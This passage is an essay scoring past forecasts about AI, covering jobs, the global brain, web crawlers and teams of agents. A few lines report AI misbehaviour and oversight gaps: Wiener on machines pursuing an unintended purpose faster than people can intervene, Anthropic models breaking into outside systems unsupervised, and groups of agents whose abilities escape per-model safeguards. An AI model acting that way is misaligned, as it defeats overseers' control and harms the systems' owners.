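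The work people still do limits how much automation can speed up a job. If AI does four fifths of the work ten times as fast, the job takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the job would go only five times as fast, because people would still need the same time for the remaining fifth. AI now helps design its successors, as Good expected, but the intelligence explosion he described requires machines to do the rest of the design work too, including choosing what to try. Even then, they would have to wait for experiments to run.

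### Wiener on jobs

Good treated the end of work as a by-product of the intelligence explosion. Wiener expected mass unemployment much sooner and from simpler machines. In *Cybernetics*, he argued that the first industrial revolution devalued the human arm and that the next would devalue the brain, at least for simple and routine decisions. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, he predicted "an abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labour. He warned of unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like a joke. In a news report reposted by the blog Afflictor, he gave the new tools "10 or 20 years to come into their own", or less if there was a war with Russia.

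Twenty years later, in 1970, American unemployment averaged about 5 per cent, against about 25 per cent in 1933, the worst year of the depression. It has since peaked at nearly 11 per cent in the recession of 1982 and, briefly, at almost 15 per cent in April 2020 because of the pandemic. Manufacturing employment rose for almost three decades after Wiener wrote, to a peak of about 19.5 million jobs in 1979.

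Wiener left out what happens when goods get cheaper. If a machine halves the labour needed to make a radio, and the price falls so that people buy twice as many, the factory needs as many workers as before. If they buy three times as many, it needs 50 per cent more. Families that spend less on radios can also spend more on restaurants or medical care, which employ people too. Manufacturing's share of American payroll jobs still fell from about 30 per cent in 1950 to about 8 per cent now, partly because of imports. The decline Wiener foresaw did happen, but slowly, and most workers found other jobs.

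Wiener also underestimated how much automation would affect farm work. He thought that the size of the fields and the variety of crops and weather protected farm labourers from its full force, although he noticed that big farms were coming to depend on cotton-picking machines. Farming employed about one American worker in eight in 1950 and now employs fewer than one in fifty, a steeper fall than in manufacturing.

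His claim about routine mental work depended on machines that could do it, so evidence from AI tests it better than the history of factories does. That evidence is mixed. The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total employment there. Both findings suggest that firms are recruiting fewer beginners and keeping their existing staff, as we would expect if AI were starting to affect employment.

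Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a general slowdown, at least there. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before language models became popular, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to HRD America. AI may yet cause the unemployment that Wiener feared, but he expected ordinary automation to cause it by about 1970.

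| Claim | Kind | Verdict | Did other specialists expect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener: learning machines will find strategies their makers did not foresee | Mechanism | Hit | Some, since checkers programs already did |
| Wiener: they will act too fast for people to intervene in time | Consequence | Partial hit, since automatic monitors can intervene | Few |
| Wiener: they will pursue the purpose people give them, even where it differs from the one intended | Mechanism | Hit | Few |
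| Wiener: complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible | Mechanism | Unscorable, since no machine has complete intelligence | Unclear |
| Wiener's friends: master-level chess in 10 to 25 years | Date | Hit, in 1983 | Yes |
| Wiener: demand for repetitive factory labour will collapse | Consequence | Partial hit, since it declined slowly | Some |
| Wiener: this will happen within 10 or 20 years | Date | Miss | Unclear |
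| Wiener: unemployment will be worse than in the 1930s | Consequence | Miss | Few |
| Wiener: farm workers will escape the full pressure of automation | Consequence | Miss | Unclear |
| Wiener: machines will take over routine mental work | Capability | Hit | Some |
| Ashby: machines will solve problems beyond their designers | Capability | Hit | Some AI researchers |
| Ashby: they will do so by generating possibilities and selecting | Mechanism | Partial hit, since training now does much of the selecting in advance | Some |
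| Ashby: the method may solve social and economic problems | Capability | Unscorable, since he called it only possible | Few |
| Good: machines will design better machines | Capability | Partial hit, since people still share the work | Few |
| Good: an intelligence explosion will follow | Consequence | Unscorable, since no ultraintelligent machine exists | Few |
| Good: dates of 1972–89, 1978, by 2000 and 1984–2004 | Date | Miss, all four | Yes, many AI pioneers were as optimistic |
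| Good: the machine will be a very large neural network | Mechanism | Partial hit, true of today's strongest AI | Some, though many preferred hand-written rules |
| Good: it will cost $50 million to $5 billion in 1962 dollars | Mechanism | Unscorable, though today's models probably cost as much | Unclear |
| Good: no artificial brain will be really useful until it is close to an explosion | Mechanism | Miss | Unclear |
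| Good: people will program in ordinary language once translation is nearly perfect | Mechanism | Hit | Few |
| Good: machines will translate languages and write music and poetry | Capability | Hit | Yes, among AI researchers |

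## Did the computer network become a global brain?

Wiener, Ashby and Good mostly wrote about what a single machine might do, while Teilhard de Chardin cared more about what would happen when people and machines connected. His essay on the noosphere dates from 1947, when there were only a handful of electronic computers and none could exchange data with another. By the 1990s his successors had a working web to build on, so their claims are more precise and easier to check.

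### Teilhard's network

Teilhard de Chardin thought no inventor really worked alone. Every machine depended on others, so all the machines on Earth tended to form "a single, vast, organized mechanism", with people thinking together at its core. He thought radio and television already linked everyone in a kind of shared consciousness that might anticipate telepathy. Electronic computers, pulsing hundreds of thousands of times a second, relieved the brain of tedious work. They also sped up thought, which he expected to revolutionise research. He saw all these devices together as signs of "a particular kind of super-Brain".

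He also stated the limits of the comparison. In a single brain, thought arises from nerve fibres that do not think, whereas every member of the collective brain already thinks. He conceded that no distinct centre of superhuman consciousness had appeared that directed people as the "I" directs the cells of a brain, which is still true in 2026. For the present he claimed only that minds working together reach ideas that none could reach alone, such as evolution or the atom. This was already true in 1947, so it hardly counts as a forecast.

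Vidal, who commented on Teilhard de Chardin's essay line by line, considers it prescient about technology and mostly correct in its vision. He notes that Teilhard mentioned networks and computers in the same paragraph but did not connect them, as the internet later did. Vidal also thinks Teilhard underestimated computers, whose effects extend far beyond research. The essay predicted that research would become humanity's main function, but the world had only 8.8 million full-time researchers in 2018, about 0.11 per cent of its people.

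Vidal is too generous on one point. Teilhard de Chardin expected telepathy to become "both general and normal", and Vidal suggests that the internet has made it so. But Teilhard's essay describes a direct meeting of minds, and a message typed on a phone is more like a telegram. Vidal works at the same Brussels research centre as Heylighen and thanks him for his comments. He is therefore a sympathetic reader, and his criticisms carry more weight than his praise.

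### A true forecast from a false theory

Vidal's most serious criticism concerns orthogenesis, the theory that a built-in trend drives species along set lines towards greater perfection. Biologists have discarded this theory. Natural selection preserves variations that happen to help in particular circumstances, and it has no predetermined endpoint. Teilhard de Chardin believed that in humans the branches of evolution had begun to converge, and would keep converging until humanity formed one centre of reflection.

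A false theory can still produce true forecasts. Someone who believes that the Sun circles the Earth can predict tomorrow's sunrise from earlier sunrises. Similarly, anyone could have forecast that networks would spread and become denser by extending a century of telegraphs, telephones and radio, without a theory of the global brain. Vidal notes that the Belgian bibliographer Paul Otlet had anticipated something like the web in 1935, and that H. G. Wells had proposed a "world brain" in 1938.

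Teilhard de Chardin's forecast of a single centre depends on orthogenesis, the idea that evolution has a built-in direction. Without such a direction, nothing guarantees that a growing web of connections will acquire a centre. He therefore deserves some credit for noticing the growth of networks early, but that is no reason to believe his prediction about where they lead.

One of his other premises was sound. He argued that people inherit knowledge mainly through schools, libraries and example rather than genes, so it can accumulate much faster than biological change. Vidal calls this "spot on", and it is a better reason than orthogenesis to expect that improved communication would transform human thought.

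### Turchin's new level of control

In *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin explained the growth of complexity by repeated "metasystem transitions". In each one, several systems combine, as cells did in animals, and a new level of organisation emerges that controls them. In human societies, social norms came to control instincts, and critical thinking later allowed people to question and change the norms. Such transitions can arise through trial and error and natural selection, without any inner drive. But Turchin still wrote of a "plan of evolution" and kept some of Teilhard de Chardin's confidence about its direction.

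Turchin considered science the super-brain of humanity and thought it was nearing a crisis. Journals had published about 6 million articles by the 1960s and were adding 500,000 a year, so scientists had to choose between reading and working. He believed that machines could not deal with this literature satisfactorily until scientists had completely formalised their language, making it exact enough for a machine to follow. He was wrong, because language models search and summarise ordinary scientific prose. He did better in predicting that machines would begin to devise experiments themselves, and that the boundary between creative and uncreative work would keep moving upwards.

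Turchin also had "no doubt" that it would become possible, perhaps soon, to link nervous systems directly, as his superbeing required. In 2013, researchers at the University of Washington sent a signal from one person's brain over the internet to make another person's hand move. This is a very crude form of what he described, and nothing like a merging of minds.

Two later writers popularised the idea of a planetary organism. Peter Russell argued that a transition might come as the population approached 10 billion, roughly the number of cells he thought a brain needed. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and Vidal objects that numbers alone do not create organisation. Gregory Stock's *Metaman* (1993) described people and machines merging into one global organism. In *The Global Superorganism* (2007), Heylighen complained that such accounts were mostly metaphor and did not analyse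 the mechanisms, some of which he had already tried to supply himself.

### A web that learns from its readers

Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, started from the problem that nobody could sensibly arrange millions of documents by hand. They proposed software based on a rule from neuroscience, that connections between nerve cells grow stronger when the cells are active together. The software would strengthen popular links, weaken the ones that readers ignored, and try out new ones. If many readers went from a page about dogs to one about allergies and then to one about vacuum cleaners, it would test a direct link from dogs to vacuum cleaners, and show it once enough people had taken that route. In a small experiment, users' choices turned randomly connected words into a meaningful network.

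Ordinary web links never worked like this. Authors still place them, and they stay until somebody removes them. But companies built the same kind of learning into their own services. Online shops recommend what earlier buyers of a product also bought. A Google executive testified in the 2023 US antitrust trial that the company's search engine uses records of people's clicks. Heylighen and Bollen expected the whole web to share these associations, but companies keep them private and use them partly to sell things.

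Their second mechanism was a way of searching called spreading activation. Search engines in 1996 matched words, so a search for "pet" and "disease" could miss an article about animal illness. Heylighen and Bollen proposed giving each search term a starting value and passing it along the links to related ideas and documents:

activation received = sum of (activation of each linked item × strength of its link)

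They imagined an owner whose dog keeps licking a mirror. Suppose the owner searches for "dog", "licking" and "mirror", and each term starts with a value of 1. The link from "dog" to "animal" has strength 0.8, from "licking" to "touching" 0.5, and from "mirror" to "glass" 0.7. If "animal", "touching" and "glass" pass their full values to an article about why animals touch glass, the article receives 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.7 = 2.0. A page only about dogs receives 1, so the search ranks the useful article first, even though that article contains none of the owner's search terms.

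People can now describe a vague problem to a chatbot and refine the question as they go, much as Heylighen and Bollen hoped, but the method is different. A language model converts words into long lists of numbers, and training gives similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts, so the model can relate "dog" to "animal" without following a link. Heylighen and Bollen also pictured agents as small programs that would travel between computers, copying themselves wherever the path divided. Today's agents usually stay where they are and request pages from other computers. According to *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human* (Rijo, 2026), automated requests, including those from agents, overtook human ones in May 2026 and reached 57.4 per cent of the total.

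### Knowledge everywhere

Heylighen and Bollen thought it safe to assume that virtually all human knowledge would be on the web "in the following years". Licklider had not expected computers to store all scientific papers, but by 1996 memory was so cheap that Heylighen and Bollen's forecast was much easier to make. Much human knowledge is now online, but copyright keeps the full text of most scanned books from readers, and many practical skills have never been written down.

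The prediction that portable wireless devices would keep people constantly connected was right, although about a quarter of the world's people were still offline in 2025. The prediction was common at the time, when mobile phones were spreading quickly.

Their boldest idea was a brain interface that would let thoughts pass to the web and back without any noticeable border. Someone puzzled by their dog's licking would only need to think about it to see an explanation. Implants have enabled some paralysed people to move a cursor or produce speech, but these remain experimental, and none delivers an answer from the web as a thought.

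They also imagined that the web would detect gaps in its knowledge and send questions to the people most likely to fill them. AI companies do something similar when they have doctors, lawyers and programmers write and rate answers in areas where their models are weak. However, the companies' staff do much of the searching for gaps, and the experts are paid.

### Where AI got its common sense

AI programs had long lacked common sense, the mass of facts so obvious that people rarely state them. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had led an effort to enter such facts by hand since 1984. Heylighen and Bollen instead proposed having millions of users add knowledge at the same time, which they wrote "eliminates this bottleneck".

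Researchers later tested programs for common sense with sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", asking what is too big. Grammar does not settle the answer, so a reader has to know that a container must be larger than its contents. In a 2016 contest, the best program got 58 per cent of such questions right, when guessing would have got about half. By 2019, a program trained mostly on text from the web was getting about 90 per cent. It had learned to predict missing words without being given a rule about suitcases, and people who write about packing generally assume that large things do not fit into small ones.

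Heylighen and Bollen were therefore right about the source of the knowledge. They were also right to reject precise, hand-written rules in favour of fuzzy associations that depend on context, an approach they compared with neural networks. Their description fits language models well, although such models became useful more than twenty years later.

Global brain researchers expected the web itself to learn, by continuously adjusting the associations in its links as people read. AI developers instead copy the web's text and train a separate neural network to predict it, so the network learns mainly from what people wrote and hardly at all from the paths they took between pages. Its training also ends on a particular date, and it has to look up anything newer. The researchers described a network that nobody controls, whereas each of the strongest models is controlled by a single company.

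Contributors alone were not enough, either. The web already had billions of pages in the 2000s, but researchers still lacked the computing power and methods to learn well from so much text. Heylighen and Bollen identified one necessary ingredient, which many AI researchers were neglecting in 1996.

### A mind or a library?

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues also emphasise the human contributors. They compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price compresses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, which people can use without understanding how anyone makes the product. A language model does something similar for written culture. In their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing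 indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers.

This is close to the idea of a global brain, but Farrell and colleagues deny that the result is anything like a mind. They argue that models have no conception of truth and only generate likely text, and that making them larger will not turn them into intelligent agents. Shalizi (2025), one of the four, calls language models "a new form of information retrieval". Farrell and Shalizi repeated the argument in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

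Their account of where the models' knowledge comes from is convincing, but events have weakened their account of what models can do. The algorithm that refuted the 3SUM conjecture in 2026 was not on any web page. The Anthropic models that broke into outside systems pursued a task for hours without human help. A system can draw its knowledge from people and still reason and pursue a goal, as educated people do. Heylighen and Bollen expected both, although they thought the web as a whole would do the thinking.

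### Do people still contribute?

Heylighen and Bollen saw little conflict between individuals and the super-brain, because knowledge does not run out when people share it. Farrell and colleagues see a lasting conflict of interest between distributors, who gain when they can get information cheaply, and producers, who gain when distribution is cheap. Large models intensify this conflict because they process so much material at once and a few companies own them.

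The 1996 paper suggested that an intelligent web might serve only people who provided some knowledge in return. That has not happened. Chatbots answer almost anyone with a connection, and their owners charge for heavier use. Many companies do train on users' conversations unless the users opt out, which is a kind of contribution, but that knowledge goes to the company, not the public web.

The reasoning behind the suggestion has held up better. Heylighen and Bollen argued that people stop answering requests if nobody answers theirs, and that businesses and academics would publish useful material because it brought them customers or reputation. Such sharing worked well for about twenty years. Users of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions for free, asked more than 2 million questions a year from 2013 to 2017.

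Stack Overflow users later almost stopped asking questions. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) compares that month with the peak of 207,204 in March 2014. The decline began before ChatGPT, as the yearly total had already fallen by 39 per cent between 2016 and 2022, and many users found the site's moderators hostile. But the total then fell from 1.3 million in 2022 to about 109,000 in 2025. The figures exclude deleted questions and people who only read the site.

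Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes research by Sharma and Li, who found that questions on familiar topics fell by 13.4 per cent after ChatGPT's launch, while those combining topics in new ways rose by 3.9 per cent, or about 1,672 a month. This suggested that AI might be removing only the repetitive questions, but their data ended in 2023. By July 2026 the site received fewer questions in total than that monthly increase, so questions combining topics in new ways must have collapsed too. Programmers still solve new problems, but they publish far fewer of the solutions where other people can read them or future models can train on them.

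### Publishers shut the door

News publishers have reacted more deliberately. They had long let search engines copy their pages in exchange for readers. In mid-2025 Google's search crawler, the program that collects pages, fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent back. The figure was 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). In December 2026 the Japanese trade publication Media Innovation reported lower figures, 1,100 for OpenAI and 42,000 for Anthropic, but publishers still get very few readers in return.

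*How many news websites block AI crawlers?* found that 48 per cent of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* that 79 per cent of nearly 100 leading British and American news sites block at least one training crawler. A manager at the *Telegraph* explained that there was "almost no value exchange". Sites usually block crawlers by posting a request in a file called robots.txt, which a crawler can ignore.

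Most other sites have not followed. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, reports that 17 per cent of sites using Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, block AI training, while fewer than 1 per cent block search engines. Since search engines also copy pages by machine, publishers seem to object to getting nothing back rather than to the copying itself. Heylighen and Bollen's argument about reciprocity would predict this.

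However, publishers that refuse to contribute can lose visitors. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) compared publishers that blocked AI crawlers with others that had not yet done so or never did. Weekly visits fell by about 7 per cent within six weeks of blocking. A separate panel of human readers showed a similar but less certain fall, so the lost visits were probably not all from bots. One likely reason for the fall is that chatbots mentioned those publishers less often. The data stop before Google put AI summaries at the top of its results in May 2024, and the effect of blocking may have changed since.

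Heylighen and Bollen suggested that the network might resolve the conflict over ownership by automatically collecting tiny payments from a very large number of users. For most of the web's history, advertising paid for free content instead. Automatic payment is now starting, with AI companies as the customers. *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026) describes Cloudflare's plan to pay publishers whose material shapes an AI answer and, by default, to block training crawlers from pages with advertising. In September the company announced a gentler arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets sites refuse AI training and still appear in search results (Cloudflare, *Have it both ways*, 2026).

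Claims without a name in the table come from Heylighen and Bollen.

| Claim | Kind | Verdict | Did other specialists expect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teilhard de Chardin: machines and communications will form one world network | Capability | Hit | Some, including Wells and Otlet |
| Teilhard de Chardin: computers will revolutionise research | Consequence | Hit | Some, among the few who knew computers |
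| Teilhard de Chardin: research will become humanity's main function | Consequence | Unscorable, for want of a deadline | Few |
| Teilhard de Chardin: telepathy will become normal | Capability | Unscorable, for want of a deadline | Few |
| Teilhard de Chardin: humanity will form a single centre of reflection | Capability | Unscorable, since he allowed millions of years | Few |
| Turchin: machines will need a fully formalised language to handle scientific literature | Mechanism | Miss | Yes, many AI researchers |
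| Turchin: machines will devise experiments | Capability | Partial hit, since people still choose most of them | Some |
| Turchin: nervous systems will exchange information directly | Capability | Partial hit, in crude experiments | Few |
| Russell: a transition will come near 10 billion people | Date | Unscorable, since the population is smaller | Few |
| The web will strengthen the links that people use | Mechanism | Partial hit, inside private services | Some |
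| Software will answer vaguely worded questions | Capability | Hit | Some |
| It will do so by spreading activation along links | Mechanism | Miss | Some |
| Virtually all human knowledge will be on the web | Capability | Partial hit | Yes, many web enthusiasts |
| This will happen "in the following years" | Date | Miss | Unclear |
| Portable wireless devices will give constant access | Capability | Hit | Yes |
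| People will control computers by thought | Capability | Partial hit, for a few patients | Yes, experiments had begun |
| Thoughts will pass between brain and web without a noticeable border | Capability | Unscorable, for want of a deadline | Few |
| The web will ask experts to fill gaps in its knowledge | Mechanism | Partial hit, since companies do much of the asking | Few |
| Millions of contributors will end AI's shortage of common-sense knowledge | Mechanism | Hit | Few |
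| An intelligent web will serve only those who contribute | Consequence | Miss | Few |
| Users will have strong reasons to keep adding knowledge | Consequence | Partial hit, weaker since chatbots spread | Some |
| Automatic small payments will reward producers of knowledge | Mechanism | Partial hit, since they are only starting | Some |

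## Did intelligence come from many machines working together?

Heylighen and Bollen expected the web as a whole to think. Other writers applied a similar idea to a single machine, arguing that a mind could consist of many parts too simple to think by themselves. How well this idea has worked depends on whether the parts are small programs, regions of a neural network or complete AI agents.

### Demons and agencies

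Oliver Selfridge, an English-American computer scientist who had studied under Wiener, proposed a program in *Pandemonium* (1959) for recognising patterns that nobody could specify in advance, such as speech. He took the name from Milton's *Paradise Lost* and called the program's components demons. He had presented an early version at a symposium in November 1958, according to History of Information's *Selfridge's Model for Learning and Adaptation to a Complex Environment*.

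Each demon in one layer detects one feature of an image, such as a sloping line. Each demon in the next layer represents a letter, and it multiplies the features by weights and adds up the results. A final demon picks the letter with the highest total. Suppose the demon for A gives sloping lines a weight of 3 and crossbars a weight of 1, while the demon for H gives upright lines a weight of 3 and crossbars a weight of 1. A shape with two sloping lines and a crossbar then scores 7 for A and 1 for H. The program learns by adjusting its weights and replacing demons that contribute little.

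Selfridge thought "an assembly of quasi-independent modules" was easier to modify than a machine whose parts all interact. Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer who had worked for Selfridge for a couple of summers, extended this approach from letters to whole minds in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. In the prologue, he proposed building a mind from many little parts, "each mindless by itself".

Minsky (1988), in *ONR Final Report 1988*, restated the theory for the US Office of Naval Research in a form that is easier to check. Parts form specialised groups called agencies, each of which stores knowledge in its own way, so agencies cannot understand one another. They can still use one another's results, as a driver uses an engine. Managing agencies work only from summaries, because the details would overwhelm them. Minsky conjectured that a growing system of common-sense knowledge would settle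 into specialised clumps with few connections between them.

Minsky supported this with an example from evolution. If a mutated gene makes a substance that serves both the heart and the brain, any change that improves the heart will probably harm the brain, so both stop improving. An accidental duplication of the gene can solve this, because each copy can then specialise. Minsky thought that learning machines needed similar separation, which he called insulation.

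### The single network

Minsky used this argument against people who hoped to reach intelligence by enlarging one neural network. He expected that as a single, highly connected network grew, the different kinds of task it was learning would interfere with each other more. He also thought such networks would be very hard to train for step-by-step work, such as counting the objects in a picture. He argued that because you can't tell from a sum which numbers went into it, nobody would be able to explain a network's decisions, and large networks would tend to become unable to reason. He wrote that enthusiasts would disagree and that "only the future will tell which view is more realistic".

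The enthusiasts were mostly right. Developers train each of today's leading models as a whole, on all kinds of text, and larger networks have generally done better at most tasks at once. A network trained only on a new task can lose an old skill, but developers largely avoid this interference by mixing the tasks. Minsky's gene was a single substance with two jobs. Size probably helped because a network with hundreds of billions of adjustable values has many more ways to improve at one job without harming another.

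Minsky was right that the weights would be hard to explain, but this did not stop networks from reasoning. His doubt about step-by-step work was partly justified, since language models were still miscounting the letters in "strawberry" in 2024. Developers have since reduced such errors by training models to write out intermediate steps and read them back. The written text keeps items separate, which Minsky thought networks did badly.

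Selfridge's reason for preferring modules also turned out to matter less than he expected, because training can adjust all of a network's values together, however much the parts interact. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten postcodes, and it developed its own feature detectors. Selfridge said in 2006 that people liked Pandemonium "but nobody uses it" (Husbands, *An Interview with Oliver Selfridge*). He was too modest, since layers of weighted feature detectors are now widely used, although they are usually not built as separate modules.

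In the same interview, Selfridge predicted that people would educate programs more than program them, once the programs had a suitable system of rewards, and that pieces of software would teach each other. Both have happened, as developers now reward models for good answers and train small models on text written by larger ones.

Societies of small, specialised programs exist outside AI. An engineer commenting on the LessWrong essay *the perceptron controversy* wrote that aircraft electronics, factory controls and electronic throttles all work this way, but that the approach does not scale up to large, complex robots.

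### Is there a society inside the network?

Minsky's defenders can point out that large networks specialise internally. Many current models contain groups of values called experts, and a router, also learned during training, sends each fragment of text to a few of them. Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its trillion values per fragment. These experts look like Minsky's clumps, but they do not divide knowledge as he imagined. The French company Mistral found no obvious link between particular experts in its Mixtral model and subjects such as biology or philosophy.

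*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared models that write out long chains of reasoning with ordinary models of the same family on 8,262 problems. After accounting for length, the output of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain questions followed by answers, and 21 points more likely to contain shifts in perspective. On one chemistry problem, its reasoning included an objection partway through that a molecule was not benzene. The ordinary model's output contained no disagreement and ended with a wrong estimate.

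The researchers then trained small models on an arithmetic game, rewarding them only for correct answers in the right format. The models talked to themselves more as training went on, although they weren't rewarded for it. Models trained first on dialogues also learned faster than those trained first on monologues, especially early in training. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), which builds on these experiments, concludes that good reasoning is a social process even within one mind.

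The arithmetic experiment is good evidence that internal argument helps. Another AI model identified the conversational behaviour, but it agreed substantially with a human rater. Kim, Lai and colleagues cite Minsky as a forerunner, but the resemblance to his theory is loose, and DeepSeek-R1 is more like one person arguing both sides of a question. Minsky's agencies are mindless and cannot understand one another, whereas every "voice" in the model's reasoning comes from the same capable network and can use everything written so far.

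### One agent against several

Separate AI agents come closer to a society, because each has its own memory and has to send messages to the others. Companies have reported large gains from teams of agents, but the teams often used many times as much computing as a single agent would. A fair test would give the team and the single agent the same amount of computing.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic test in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, covering 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. They gave teams and single agents the same tools, instructions and limit on total steps. Some teams had a coordinator, some debated as equals, some combined the two, and in others the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. The table gives the average score on each kind of task.

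| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Searching the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Routine office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Teams lowered performance by 0.3 per cent on average, but individual results included very large gains and losses. Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third studies operations. A coordinator then combines their findings. A single agent working through the same sources one at a time tended to run out of steps before it had looked widely enough.

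Making a wall in the building game Minecraft takes three steps, each of which depends on the one before: looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to checking the inventory, which everyone could already see, and a third to the crafting. Only the third job was necessary, and the other two used up steps and messages. Communication generally added a lot of overhead, and teams needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance.

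Kim, Gu and colleagues also report that agents working separately amplified errors 17-fold. That figure is an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures. Teams' failure rate on tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's.

They derived a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. If it holds, teams will become less useful as models improve. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on about 7,950 simulated conversations with airline, shop and telephone customers. The team of agents had one to plan and talk to the customer, another to use the database and a third to advise on company policy. Yang and Shi capped the tokens the team could generate, basing the limit on the single agent's use.

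The team scored 28 percentage points lower on average. In the two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, it lost by 13 and 22 points. With no cap, it at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens. The team had a serious flaw. Its planner never saw the technical descriptions of the tools it was giving orders about, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of its orders to change records exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not rerun the full experiment. A better team might have done better, so the result is mainly evidence against assuming that a sensible-looking division of roles will help enough to justify the extra tokens.

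Other comparisons have had similar results. Yang and Shi describe work by Tran and Kiela, who gave a single agent and several kinds of agent teams equal thinking budgets. The single agent did best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest.

There is less evidence on large populations of agents. In 2024 the company Altera ran simulations in Minecraft with up to about a thousand agents, which took on different jobs and spread a joke religion from town to town. The experiment tested whether agents would form something like a society, not whether a thousand of them could solve a problem that one could not.

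### Votes and shared mistakes

Separate opinions help most when they go wrong in different ways. Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 78.4 per cent of the time. With eleven such judges, it is right about 92 per cent of the time. If the three always make the same mistakes, the vote is right 70 per cent of the time, no better than one judge. If they think alike on half the questions and independently on the rest, it is right 74.2 per cent of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when each judge is usually wrong, so three independent judges who are each right 40 per cent of the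 time are right only 35.2 per cent of the time as a group.

Copies of one model have the same parameters, so they tend to share mistakes. Some randomness in choosing each word makes their answers differ, and a vote can then remove occasional errors, but not errors that every copy learned in training. Copies that start from the same text have even more in common, as Anthropic found when it restarted Claude Mythos 5.

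*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) compares giving a fixed amount of computing to one stronger agent with dividing it among many weaker ones. Which does better depends on how quickly an agent improves with more computing. If nine independent agents each do slightly better than chance, a majority vote multiplies their small edge over chance by about 2.5. If an agent's edge grows with the fourth root of its computing, each of the nine has 58 per cent of the edge that one agent would have with the whole budget, and the vote raises this to 142 per cent. If the edge grows with the square root, each has only a third, and the vote raises this to 82 per cent, so the single agent does better even though the nine make independent mistakes.

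Checking can help more than voting. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes agents that write programs together with proofs that the programs are correct. When the system split a proof into subgoals and shared the results, it could make about 1,200 calls to the model before starting a second, independent attempt became a better use of computing. An agent working through the proof in sequence reached that point after about 22 calls. The work divides well, and a proof checker rejects bad pieces before they reach the rest. Teams therefore do best when a task has independent parts that a reliable test can judge.

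### Could a network become the general intelligence?

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: engineers might build intelligent computers, large networks and their users might "wake up", people might become closely joined to computers, or biologists might improve the brain. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the internet was progressing fastest and might get there first. He also thought a strongly superhuman mind would probably be a society of mind with some very competent members.

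No computer network has become intelligent on its own. The internet mainly contributed text, which developers used to train separate models. Vinge also thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely much easier than building pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans, whereas engineers would first have to work out what people are and then build machines to match. But developers found that they could train a neural network on people's writing without first understanding intelligence. AI working alone has since overtaken people working with computers at chess and at finding some proofs.

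In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind revive the idea of a network that becomes intelligent. They suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents. For example, one agent might search for news, another extract figures from company filings, a third analyse them and a fourth coordinate the work. They credit Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that superintelligent abilities would more likely come from many limited AI services than from one agent.

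Tomašev and colleagues' main argument is economic. The best model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper, specialised ones, and software is developed to route each task to a suitable agent. General ability could then emerge without anyone planning it or immediately noticing. They propose looking for networks that routinely solve problems beyond the ability of any single member, across a wide range of subjects. They warn that developers mostly test and control individual models, so safeguards could miss a dangerous ability that only the group has.

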